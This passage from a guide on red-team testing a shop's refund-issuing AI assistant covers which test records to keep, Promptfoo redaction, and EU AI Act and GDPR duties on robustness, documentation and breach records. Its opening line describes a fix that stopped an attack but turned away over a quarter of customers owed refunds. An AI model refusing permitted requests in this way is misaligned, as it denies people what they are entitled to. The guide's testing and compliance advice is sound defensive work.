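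If the team had retested only the attack, it would have recorded a complete success while turning away more than a quarter of the customers who were owed money.

### Which records to keep

For each run that affects a release, the shop should keep the test report and the full traces, along with:

- the exact files of attacks and legitimate requests that it ran;
- the gate's limits, the result, and the name and reasons of anyone who overrode it;
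- the history of each finding, from the first report to the last retest.

Promptfoo can remove prompts and replies from its saved results to protect privacy. That makes sense for samples from real customers, once someone has reviewed them. For tests with fictional customers, the shop should keep the text, because without it nobody can check a disputed verdict.

### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They have to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The Act doesn't prescribe a tool or an acceptable attack success rate, but Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. A release gate with written limits would help show that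 they have done this.

The Act also requires technical documentation for a high-risk system, which must describe the system's cybersecurity measures and include dated, signed test reports. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, and must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment (including scoring applicants' CVs) and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because answering customers and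 issuing small refunds aren't among the listed uses.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the shop if it serves customers in the EU. Article 32 requires security measures suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether they work. The shop must also be able to show that it complies, and Article 33 requires it to document every personal data breach, the effects and its response. If the assistant discloses a real customer's address to a stranger, the history of that finding becomes part of this record.

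The same law limits how long the shop may keep personal data, so it can't store every live conversation indefinitely in case a tester wants it. The shop can rewrite a conversation as a regression case with an invented customer, then delete the original when its retention period ends, unless it must keep the original for the breach record or a legal claim.
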